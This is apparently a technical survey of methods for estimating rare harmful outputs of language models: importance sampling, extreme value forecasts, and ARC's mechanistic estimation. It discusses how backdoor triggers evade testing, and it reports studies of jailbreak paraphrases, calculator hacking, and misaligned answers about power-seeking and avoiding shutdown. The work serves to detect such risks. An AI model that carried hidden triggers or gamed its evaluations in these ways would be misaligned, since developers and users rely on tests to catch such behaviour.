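If a query has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ and is asked 100,000 times, the probability of at least one bad response is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)^100,000, or about 99.995%. The developer should expect about ten bad responses. Yet a tester who tried that query 100 times would have a 99% chance of seeing none.

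### Sampling from a model that misbehaves more often

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful behaviour a test can miss when it checks only one response per request. They gave 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no jailbreak wording, to five open-weight models trained to refuse such requests. They first recorded each model's response when it always picked its most likely next token, then sampled 10,000 responses to every request. A small language model judged which responses were harmful.

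| Model | Requests with a harmful response, most likely tokens only | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may come from the judge's errors. If the judge flagged one in 10,000 harmless responses as harmful, 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful response even if the model never gave one. Olmo's 17.9% shows that the judge's error rate on Olmo's refusals was lower than that, but the rate could have been higher on other models' refusals. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

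Drawing 10,000 responses per query takes a lot of compute, and if the probability of a harmful response is 10⁻³, only about ten of them would be harmful. The team therefore used importance sampling. They sampled from a proxy, a modified copy of the model that gives harmful responses more often, and reweighted the responses to match the original model's distribution.

To build the proxy, they took the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, which gave a direction associated with refusing. Removing part of each activation's component along that direction makes the model refuse less often, but removing too much makes the proxy's responses so different from the original model's that a few very large importance weights can dominate the estimate.

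Two other settings keep the proxy close to the original model. One blends the two models' probabilities for each next token. The other lets the proxy generate only the start of a response, which the original model then finishes. Tokens the original model generates have no effect on the weight, so a long response doesn't accumulate hundreds of ratios. The team tuned the settings on 10% of the queries, choosing the combination that gave the highest probability to the harmful responses the original model was most likely to produce.

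With 1,000 samples per query, the proxy's estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. Angell and colleagues say the proxy needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and that 500 are enough to estimate a probability of around 10⁻⁴. They also estimated how often Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B flattered the user or made up facts, using 20 leading questions for each behaviour. The proxy was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

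The comparison is a weak check on the lowest probabilities. At a probability of 10⁻⁴, direct sampling is expected to find one harmful response in 10,000 samples, so the ground truth is very noisy. The team also left out queries for which direct sampling found nothing. A query with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ therefore entered the comparison only if it produced a harmful response, which made its measured probability at least ten times too high. Estimates far below 10⁻⁴ have no direct check.

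The estimates were still good enough to show how much wording matters. The team had Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful response rose from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.28 under the most harmful paraphrase. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such jumps, but direct sampling confirmed the pattern. With 100 responses per query, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 11% of a subset of the original requests and to 61% of their most harmful paraphrases. An estimate for one query may therefore be a poor predictor for its paraphrases.

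The experiments covered only single exchanges with models that don't reason before answering. The method needs access to the model's weights and a proxy that produces the behaviour being estimated. If a backdoored model has a small chance of running an attacker's command on any input, a proxy that merely refuses less may never produce that command, and the estimate will then be zero. The splitting method of Liu and colleagues needs no proxy because it samples only from the original model.

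### From tested queries to the worst of many

Accurate elicitation probabilities for every test query don't cover the queries that nobody tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a way to forecast the highest elicitation probability among many new queries.

Give each query a score that rises with its elicitation probability, and let F(t) be the probability that a random query scores at most t. The worst of n queries scores at most t only if all n of them do. If the queries are independent, which a shared cause would prevent, then

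P(worst of n is at most t) = F(t)ⁿ.

For large n, the answer depends on values of F very close to 1. With a million queries, F(t) = 0.999999 gives a 37% chance that the worst query stays below t, while F(t) = 0.99999 gives about 0.005%. A developer with 1,000 test queries can't tell these two values of F apart, so they have to extrapolate.

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with such extrapolations. Its central result is that, under fairly general conditions, the suitably rescaled maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three families of distributions. Jones's team assumed the Gumbel family, and that the fraction of queries scoring above t, S(t) = 1 − F(t), follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale when t is high:

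log S(t) ≈ at + b, with a negative.

When S(t) is small, F(t)ⁿ is close to exp(−n × S(t)). Substituting the line log S(t) = at + b gives exp(−exp(at + b + log n)), which is a Gumbel distribution. Raising n moves this distribution to higher scores without changing its shape.

The score is −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A straight line fitted to the probabilities would eventually rise above 1, the maximum probability, but the score has no upper limit. It is about −3.1 for p = 10⁻¹⁰, −2.2 for p = 10⁻⁴ and 2.3 for p = 0.9.

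The developer fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test set, where the i-th highest of m scores corresponds to a fraction of about i/m. Setting S equal to 1/n then gives the score that one query in n exceeds:

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a.

Converting Q(n) back to a probability gives the forecast for the worst of n queries. The worst query's actual probability varies between sets of n queries and exceeds the forecast about 63% of the time.

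Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻¹⁰ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁸. If the scores follow a straight line, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by the same fraction, here a fifth. The exponent therefore goes from −8 at 1,000 queries to −6.4 at 10,000, −5.1 at 100,000 and −4.1 at a million. The forecast for the worst of a million queries is about 8 × 10⁻⁵, roughly 8,000 times the highest probability in the test.

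Jones and colleagues motivate the Gumbel assumption with an analogy between searching through more queries and training a language model with more compute, which lowers the model's error at a predictable rate. The evidence for the method comes from its results rather than from this analogy.

### How close the forecasts came

The main experiment covered ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological hazards. For each, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries that tried to draw out one piece of information. A query's elicitation probability was the chance that the model being tested would reply with one particular sentence. This probability takes a single pass through the model to compute. The team tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models, forecasting from test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to deployments of 10,000 to 90,000.

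The method was compared with a log-normal fit, which treats the scores of all test queries as normally distributed and calculates the expected maximum. Most test queries have low scores, so these largely determine the log-normal forecast, whereas the Gumbel line depends only on the ten highest scores.

| Forecast | Gumbel line, average error | Log-normal fit, average error |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the new queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
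| Fraction of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.80 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one bad response (1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1.7 means the forecast was off by a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of their forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so a developer should expect an occasional forecast to be useless.

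Increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the error for the worst query by 0.68 orders of magnitude with the Gumbel line, but by only 0.08 with the log-normal fit. The Gumbel line was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit.

The probability of one exact sentence is a poor estimate of the probability of a harmful answer, since a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether a key word appeared anywhere in them. The average error in forecasting the worst query's probability was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that deployment would bring nothing worse than the test. These deployments had at most 10,000 queries, and the highest probabilities were often so high that an error of several orders of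 magnitude was hardly possible.

The team also wrote about 100,000 system prompts and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. On questions where no test prompt made the misaligned answer the more likely one, the Gumbel line had an average error of 0.19 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal fit. When the team averaged over sets of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

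Each of these deployments was at most about a thousand times as large as its test set. The same mathematics can extend the line to billions of queries, but Jones's team had no data showing that the line stays straight that far.

### Later tests of such forecasts

Angell and colleagues also made a forecast with the same formula, F(t)ⁿ, using their better estimates of elicitation probability. They estimated F from a random 30% of 7,725 paraphrased requests, and their forecast of the highest elicitation probability among the rest matched the measured value well.

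This was a much easier task. The unseen set was only about 2.3 times as large as the test set, and because every request had 25 paraphrases, almost every unseen query had a paraphrase in the test set. The team presents the forecast as an application of extreme value theory, but they used the observed frequencies for F and didn't fit a tail. Observed frequencies give zero probability to anything worse than the worst test query, so they would be no help in forecasting for a deployment a thousand times larger.

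Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They applied the Gumbel line to real user prompts that had been marked as toxic by the moderation system of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The elicitation probability was the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. At the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst, the true highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

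Forty-four prompts is a small test set, and the results were different with larger ones. With 5,000 test prompts and 50,000 deployment prompts, the forecast was too high on average for four of the five scores that Schwarzer and Niekum examined. For a score based on the probability of harmful words, the forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. A developer therefore can't assume that the forecast will overestimate the risk rather than underestimate it.

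They trace the errors to three causes. Chance variation in the top ten scores tends to make the forecast too high, which may explain why Jones's team saw more overestimates than underestimates. Curvature in the tail can make it too high or too low. A rare kind of query missing from the test set makes it too low, sometimes by a lot.

All these experiments also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. In one of their experiments, Schwarzer and Niekum instead took the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks, and the squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

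In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) checked predicted rates of misbehaviour against real use. They took conversations from an earlier model, had a new model write the next response, and counted how often it misbehaved. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for a behaviour called calculator hacking, which occurred in about 35 of every 100,000 responses, 21 times the predicted rate. The largest errors arose mainly because the test environment didn't reproduce the real one, especially the tools available to the model. Changes in users' queries mattered less. This is mildly encouraging for forecasts that assume stable queries, but Williams and colleagues counted fairly common behaviours and didn't extrapolate to rarer ones.

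### A switch that no test query sets off

Extreme value theory forecasts rare behaviour by extrapolating from the tail of the output probabilities that a developer has already observed. It cannot forecast an abrupt trigger, because such a trigger has no effect until its condition is met and so leaves no trend in that tail to extrapolate.

Take the worked example, in which the forecast for the worst of a million queries was 8 × 10⁻⁵. Suppose the model also has a backdoor that one query in a million sets off, raising its elicitation probability to 0.9. If G is the distribution of scores for ordinary queries and H is the distribution for triggered ones, the full distribution is

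F(t) = (1 − 10⁻⁶) × G(t) + 10⁻⁶ × H(t).

A test of 1,000 queries has a 99.9% chance of containing no triggered query, so the developer sees only G. The forecast is the same as it would be for a model without the backdoor.

| Queries in deployment | Forecast for the highest elicitation probability | Chance that a triggered query occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1% |
| 100,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 10% |
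| 1 million | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 63% |
| 10 million | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.995% |

The line also implies a chance of about 0.7% that the model gives any bad response across ten million queries. In fact, about ten of those queries set off the backdoor, and about nine of the ten get a bad response. The forecast describes ordinary queries perfectly, and a better fit to the ten highest scores would not change the forecast. The developer would need three million test queries to have a 95% chance of including at least one triggered query, and at that point they could find the problem by looking at the responses.

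Schwarzer and Niekum say more generally that no forecaster can predict scores on rare inputs from common inputs alone if scores on the common inputs carry little information about the rare scores. They propose instead training the model until the forecast from a small test set matches the worst result in a larger simulated deployment. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and about 0.3% of the prompts were much stronger attacks that the test set usually lacked. This training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60.

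But the simulated deployments used in training contained those stronger attacks. If nobody can produce a triggered query, the training won't include the trigger. The method can also damage the model. Schwarzer and Niekum don't count their first runs on WildChat prompts as evidence, because the trained models they checked answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A gentler version barely changed ordinary answers and reduced the squared error by a factor of about three.

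Searching through queries in stages doesn't help with abrupt triggers either. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply subset simulation to random artificial prompts, with each stage requiring a more severe response. They could estimate how often a model gives extremely long responses with as few as 200 model calls, and they tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open-weight models. The method works for length because one response can be slightly longer than another, so each stage can improve on the last. An abrupt trigger produces no intermediate responses to guide the search. Eshra and colleagues also warn that their probabilities apply to the artificial prompts and don't estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

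Forecasting is much more likely to work when the trigger is graded. Suppose the 2032 model becomes more likely to misbehave with each clue that the year is late enough. Queries with two or three clues would already have higher elicitation probabilities, even if none of them produced a bad response in testing. If each extra clue makes queries ten times rarer and shrinks the exponent by a fifth, the scores follow exactly the line in the worked example. Some unintended triggers seem to be graded. The model that Dubiński and colleagues trained on poisonous fish recipes misbehaved about twice as often after a remark about a fishing trip as when asked about the maritime industry. If a trigger had no effect until five clues were present, the scores would still look flat in a small test.

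The method also suits a trigger whose condition is common but whose effect is weak. Suppose one query in 100 meets the condition, which raises the elicitation probability from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁴. A test of 1,000 queries contains about ten such queries, and sampling one response to each has only a 0.1% chance of showing the behaviour. The elicitation probabilities would reveal the trigger, because they would be a million times higher for those queries than for the rest. They would also reveal a model that misbehaves at random on any query with probability 10⁻⁸, which sampling 1,000 responses would almost certainly miss.

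But a developer has to know what to look for to compute probabilities that small. Jones's fast method needs the exact sentence or key word in advance, and Angell's proxy has to produce the behaviour often enough to sample. A developer worried about one known piece of dangerous information can meet these requirements, but one who suspects a backdoor may not know what it does, and can measure only the probabilities of the outputs they think to check.

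## Estimating the probability from the weights instead of from samples

Every method described so far begins by running the model on random inputs, inputs found by search, or test queries. If none of those runs shows any trace of the trigger, the estimate will miss it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to avoid this by working out how often a behaviour occurs from the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so nobody would have to find an input that shows the behaviour. Such a procedure, called a mechanistic estimator, deduces a model's average behaviour from its weights without assuming that unseen inputs resemble seen ones.

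The Alignment Research Center's basic approach joins the model and the catastrophe detector into one network that outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The estimator starts with the input distribution and computes how each layer in turn changes it. The estimate is the probability that the final distribution assigns to an output of 1. The exact distribution soon becomes too complicated to write down, so after each layer the estimator replaces it with the closest member of a simpler family, which in the first version is the Gaussian distributions.

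### A Gaussian passing through two neurons

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The first layer computes

z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂.

Each of these then goes through a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The output y is the sum of the two results, and the detector fires if y is above 6.

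Means, variances and covariances determine a Gaussian completely, so the estimator only needs to track those. They are easy to calculate for z₁ and z₂, which are Gaussian. After the ReLU the values are no longer Gaussian, since each is exactly 0 half the time. The estimator calculates their means, variances and covariance with standard formulas, then continues as if they were Gaussian.

| Stage | Mean | Variance | Covariance of the two neurons |
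|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ReLU (z₁ and z₂) | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| After the ReLU | 0.399 | 0.341 | 0.180 |
| Output y | 0.798 | 1.04 | – |

The variance of y is the sum of the two variances plus twice the covariance. The standard deviation of y is 1.02, so the threshold of 6 is 5.1 standard deviations above the mean. If y is Gaussian, it exceeds the threshold with a probability of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷.

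This network is small enough to check. In practice, y exceeds 6 only when both neurons are active. In that case y equals 1.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, which is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.79. The threshold of 6 is 3.35 standard deviations above 0, so the true probability is about 4 × 10⁻⁴. The estimate is more than 2,000 times too low, even though it uses the exact mean and variance of y. The true distribution has a longer upper tail than a Gaussian, and Gaussian propagation discards this information at the ReLU.

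### Cumulant propagation

Cumulants are a series of statistics that begins with the means (first order) and the covariances (second order). Third-order cumulants measure how lopsided a distribution is. A Gaussian's cumulants are all zero from the third order up, so these higher cumulants describe how a distribution differs from a Gaussian. Cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2022, works like Gaussian propagation but tracks cumulants up to a chosen order K.

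The third cumulant κ₃ of y is the average cube of its distance from its mean, which is 1.66 here. If σ is the standard deviation, s is the number of standard deviations from the mean to the threshold, and φ is the standard Gaussian density, then the third cumulant changes the estimate to

P(y > 6) ≈ (Gaussian estimate) + κ₃/(6σ³) × (s² − 1) × φ(s).

This gives about 6 × 10⁻⁶, which is 35 times higher than the Gaussian estimate but still about 66 times too low.

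Low-order cumulants describe a wide network with random weights much better than a narrow one like this two-neuron network, because individual neurons' departures from a Gaussian tend to average out when many neurons are summed. The ratio κ₃/σ³ is 1.56 for y, but would be about 0.1 for a sum over 256 independent ReLU neurons.

Tracking every cumulant up to a high order takes a lot of computation. Counting every ordering of the neurons, a layer with 256 neurons has 256 means, about 65,000 covariances, about 17 million third-order cumulants and about 4.3 billion fourth-order ones. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) store the higher-order cumulants in a compressed form, which speeds up the calculation by a factor of roughly the network's width.

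They also found that the algorithm's accuracy depends heavily on which quantities it approximates. A simple approximation of the covariance of two neurons after the ReLU multiplies their covariance before it by ½ × ½, because each ReLU lets changes through half the time. For a covariance of 0.0625, which is typical at width 256, the result is within about 2% of the true value. For a neuron's variance, which is its covariance with itself, the same approximation gives 0.25 instead of 0.341. This error doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, so the algorithm of Wu and colleagues computes such terms separately. When they removed this correction and a related one, the error no longer fell with width and the algorithm did worse than sampling.

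### Two flaws in going layer by layer

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers any method that models one layer at a time fundamentally flawed. One of its two reasons is that such a method doesn't keep track of how the network computed each value, which is why the method failed on the network that computes the same thing twice. ARC suggests modeling all the layers together, so that the estimator can detect that two layers do the same calculation.

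Modelling everything together leads to the other flaw, a dilemma about impossible activations. The two-neuron network shows one side of it. After the ReLU, the estimator models each neuron as a Gaussian with mean 0.399 and standard deviation 0.584, which gives a 25% chance of a negative value, although a ReLU never outputs one. If a later part of the network misbehaved whenever it received a negative value from this neuron, the estimator would assign a 25% probability to something that can't happen. More generally, any check the network makes on its own consistency would always pass in reality but sometimes fail in the estimate.

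Allowing only combinations of activations that some input can produce is too strict a fix, because the estimate is then the exact probability of catastrophe for some distribution of inputs. Suppose a function on a million inputs has a 50% chance of returning 0 everywhere and a 50% chance of returning 1 on exactly one input, and nobody can feasibly tell which. A sensible estimate of how often it returns 1 is one in two million. An estimator restricted to real inputs can give a positive number only if it puts some probability on the one input that returns 1. Since it isn't feasible to find that input or even determine whether it exists, the estimate will generally be zero.

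ARC concludes that the estimate should probably not come from any single distribution over activations. An estimator could instead track summary statistics, such as means and covariances, and correct any contradictions it detects between them, though others might remain undetected. This is a research direction that does not yet have an algorithm.

### The matching sampling principle

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center adopted a clearer goal, which is to do at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation. It calls the conjecture that this is always possible the matching sampling principle. Let M_θ be a network with weights θ, now including the catastrophe detector, and let G be the estimator. G also receives π, an explanation of the network's structure, and ε, a number that sets the accuracy required. In its first form, the principle says that every kind of network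 has an estimator G, and every choice of weights has an explanation π no longer than a constant multiple of θ, such that for every ε:

- G takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run M_θ on 1/ε² inputs;
- (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² × Var(M_θ(x));
- G is mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the average squared error of an estimate from 1/ε² random samples. If ε = 0.01, for example, G may take about as long as 10,000 runs of the network and must be as accurate as an estimate from those runs.

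The explanation is a formal object for an algorithm to use. ARC expects it to be as large as the network and possibly just as incomprehensible to a person. Most interpretability research instead looks for partial explanations that people can understand.

The first form has a loophole, because π could simply state the answer. ARC closes it by giving the network a second input c, the context, which is chosen at random after the explanation is fixed. The requirement then becomes

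E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].

If there are many possible contexts, a list of all the answers would be too long to fit in π, so the explanation has to contain something more general about how the network works.

ARC's argument for the principle is that any effect large enough for sampling to detect must have a cause. Suppose a simple calculation predicts that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 half the time, but it really does so 49% of the time. About 10,000 samples would show the difference. One possible cause is that different parts of the circuit use the same input bits, and π can include this fact. Another is that only the first 10 bits matter and the circuit happens to output 1 for slightly fewer than half of their 1,024 combinations. π can then specify that only these bits matter, and G can check the combinations itself.

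The same example shows why ARC asks only that G match sampling in general. If G has time to check just 512 of the 1,024 combinations, its estimate will be only slightly better than one from 512 random samples, because the outputs have no further structure for G to use.

Wu and colleagues call the conjecture bold, and nobody has proved it. They point out that it would let someone estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and each program's strengths and weaknesses, without having them play.

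### What "mechanistic" means

Without the third condition, the principle would be trivial, since G could satisfy it by sampling. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but informally it requires the estimator to deduce the average output from the network's structure and never to treat the inputs it has checked as representative of the rest.

Suppose a network takes 30 bits as input, and a crude analysis suggests that its average output is 0. The network is then run on 100 inputs and outputs 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1. According to the Alignment Research Center, a mechanistic estimator should return 100/2³⁰, or about one in ten million, because only 100 outputs are known and nothing yet found in the network's structure implies that the others are also 1. If the network does always output 1, there should be a short explanation of why, and the estimator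 can give the right answer once it has that explanation.

This seems perverse for an ordinary network, but less so for one with a trigger, such as the 2032 model.

The rule also applies to parts of the network. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) explains that mechanistic estimation doesn't allow inferring that two neurons are correlated in general because they are correlated on 100 samples. It does allow choosing at random which parts to examine closely. The aim is to break the network into simple pieces that "can't conspire against you", which requires the pieces to be independent as well as simple. Independence is usually harder to establish than simplicity, as the five detectors with a shared blind spot showed.

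A mechanistic estimate can be very crude. ARC's *AlgZoo* gives the example of a model that has to choose between ten numbers. One could estimate its accuracy at 10% before any analysis.

### Why matching sampling is not enough for a rare event

For rare events, a useless estimator can easily satisfy the inequality in the principle. If a catastrophe has probability p, estimating p from n random samples gives an average squared error of p(1 − p)/n. An estimator that always answers zero has a squared error of p², so it is more accurate than sampling whenever n is less than (1 − p)/p, or roughly 1/p.

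Suppose p is one in a billion and the developer can run the model a million times. Sampling has an average squared error of about 10⁻¹⁵, while answering zero has a squared error of 10⁻¹⁸, a thousand times smaller. An estimator that answers zero for every network would therefore meet the standard here without using any information about the network. The principle rules out this estimator only when the budget approaches a billion runs, and ordinary sampling would begin to find the catastrophe at that point anyway.

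A useful estimate needs an error that is small relative to p, the probability being estimated. To get within about 50% of a one-in-a-billion probability using the computation of a million runs, an estimator would need a squared error of 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is 4,000 times smaller than that of sampling.

ARC expects its estimators to do this well on trained networks because trained networks have a lot of structure to exploit, as in the example of the three independent predicates. It hopes that an estimator that matches sampling even on the least favourable networks will do far better on favourable ones. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the principle, since an estimator could match sampling on every network and still give an estimate of zero for every rare event. Only tests on rare events could show that the approach works for triggers.

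### Results on random problems

ARC began with problems that have random parameters and no training. These need no explanation π, because there is no structure to explain.

The first was about half-spaces, each of which contains all the directions on one side of a flat surface through the origin. Given k random half-spaces, the task is to estimate what fraction of directions lie in all of them. The fraction would be 1/2ᵏ if the half-spaces were independent, but two whose central directions are 60 degrees apart share 1/3 of all directions instead of 1/4. This fraction is also the probability that a one-layer ReLU network with k neurons outputs all zeros on a random input, so the task is a very simple version of estimating the probability of a rare output.

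ARC's algorithm adds one half-space at a time. It represents the region covered so far with a simple polynomial, multiplies this by the function for the next half-space, and replaces the product with the best polynomial approximation its compute budget allows. The estimate is the average of the last polynomial. Methods that alternate between an exact step and a simplifying step are called deduction–projection estimators, and cumulant propagation is another example.

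ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the approach to other averages of products of random factors. Examples include the probability that a random 3-SAT formula is true, which is the kind of problem ARC used to illustrate conditioning on a common cause, and the permanent of a table, which is the sum of the products from every way of picking one entry in each row and column. The algorithms roughly match or beat sampling on half-spaces and random 3-SAT, apart from logarithmic factors in the running time. They are further behind sampling on permanents of tables of zeros and ones. Matching sampling turned out to be trivial for tables of plus and minus ones.

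The most substantial result so far is for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks that alternate between multiplying by a matrix of weights and applying a function such as ReLU. Wu and colleagues estimated the average output of MLPs with random weights on Gaussian inputs. They proved that, for a fixed number of layers, their best algorithm reaches a squared error of ε² in about n/ε² steps, where n is the width of the network. Sampling takes about n²/ε² steps, or n times as many. For the proof, they assumed that the functions between layers are polynomials and that ε² is at most about 1/n².

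Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide and took the correct answers from 17 billion samples. At width 256, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the algorithm did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. With K = 3, doubling the depth would make the squared error eight times larger, whereas the error of sampling doesn't increase with depth.

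These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling does, because nobody has seriously tried to make them fast.

Wu and colleagues also tested rare events. They took networks with four hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is a probability. Their algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. With that many samples, an event of probability below about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ usually doesn't appear, and sampling does worse than always answering zero. The algorithm had a relative error of under 30% for probabilities a hundred times lower, around 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, where its squared error was more than 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling. It beat every alternative, including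 answering zero, down to probabilities of around 2 × 10⁻⁸.

This is the first clear case of a mechanistic estimator that works well where sampling is useless, and it meets the stricter standard of relative accuracy. But rare events in a random network probably occur when many small influences happen to add up in the same direction, which a near-Gaussian description captures well. A trigger is a specific structure that random weights are very unlikely to contain, so the experiment didn't test whether cumulant propagation can detect one.

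### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026, ARC opened its White-Box Estimation Challenge with the competition platform AIcrowd to find better algorithms for random MLPs. The later rounds offer at least $100,000 in total prizes. An entry receives the weights of a random ReLU network and must predict each neuron's average activation on Gaussian inputs. AIcrowd notes that ARC's own methods beat sampling on wide networks but break down as the networks get deeper.

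The first phase after the warm-up round used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, much deeper than those in the paper. Each entry could use up to 2.72 × 10¹¹ arithmetic operations, about as many as running the network 65,000 times. The score multiplied the squared error in the last layer by the fraction of the allowed operations used, so an estimate could beat a more accurate one by using fewer operations.

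Contestants took very different approaches. In *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, Henry (2026) tried to keep a version of ARC's own method usable at this depth, with Anthropic's Claude proposing experiments and writing the code. In *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations*, an entrant who goes by skibidi toilet (2026) used the fact that these ReLU networks have no bias terms, so doubling the input doubles the output. This lets the estimator average over the input's length exactly. It then uses spherical cubature to estimate the remaining average over directions from the network's outputs at well-chosen points.

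A method of this second kind is closer to efficient sampling than to deduction, since it still infers the average from the inputs it tries. The contest allows entries to use sampling, analysis of the weights or a mixture of the two, according to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open*. A low score therefore does not always mean progress towards a mechanistic estimator, and a method that evaluates the network at chosen points could miss a trigger just as random tests do.

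### What is missing for trained transformers

Cumulant propagation works on wide random networks because the low-order cumulants contain most of the information, but training can change that. In the earlier example, twenty features were all active together on one input in 10,000, although every pair was uncorrelated. An estimator that tracked only covariances would miss this connection. Third-order cumulants would capture it, because any three of the features are active together a hundred times as often as they would be if they were independent. But a layer with 10,000 neurons has more than 160 billion sets of three, and a more complicated trigger might show up only at higher orders.

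The estimator therefore needs a way to choose which cumulants to track, which the explanation π would provide. An earlier proposal from the Alignment Research Center faced the same problem. It described each layer as a sum of independent features and fitted them by calculation instead of sampling, so the fit could in principle reflect very rare inputs. But the fitting procedure favored features that describe typical activations. It could therefore omit a feature for lethality, which might be crucial for predicting catastrophes but almost useless for describing ordinary inputs. Finding a measure of fit that gives enough weight to rare catastrophes is an open problem.

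In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) began its study of trained networks with a very simple case, a network with one very wide hidden layer in which training adjusts only the last set of weights. ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work even there, because training could make a high-order cumulant the most important one. Its partial solution stores a list of the network's polynomial coefficients in π and calculates the cumulants of the output from them. ARC says the remaining difficulty is adding up an infinite series of terms quickly enough.

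A language model differs from this in almost every respect. It is deep, training adjusts all its weights, and its inputs are text instead of Gaussian noise. It is also usually a transformer, and ARC lists even transformers with random weights as an open question. Networks that reuse the same weights are another open problem, which ARC expects to be much harder than random MLPs. A language model reuses its weights for each token it writes, so estimating the probability of a long harmful answer may involve a similar difficulty. The calculation would also have to include the catastrophe detector, which may be another language model.

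Developers could also train a model to lower a mechanistic estimate, and Wu and colleagues tried this on a small scale. They trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 by lowering a calculated estimate of the difference between the two. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples. They suspect the estimates became less reliable once the weights were no longer random.

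### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's replies

Matolcsi's point about unkind and untrue prompts was part of his detailed 2025 criticism of ARC's programme. His main worry was that low probability estimation might not work at all. At the time, the evidence was Wu and Hilton's experiment, in which importance sampling beat extrapolation, and a mathematical result about a toy problem. A useful method, by contrast, would have to answer questions like how likely ChatGPT is, when sent ten randomly chosen English words, to write at least 100 words and end by saying that it wants to kill the user. A story could end like that in a great many unlikely ways, and Matolcsi didn't see how anyone could add up their probabilities. If ChatGPT can search the web while it writes, the answer also depends on what it finds there.

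The random MLP results came out after this criticism and address part of it, since ARC now has a method that beats sampling on rare events in some networks. They don't noticeably help answer the ChatGPT question. ARC's response to that question is that an estimate only needs to use all the information about the risk contained in the model or the process that trained it.

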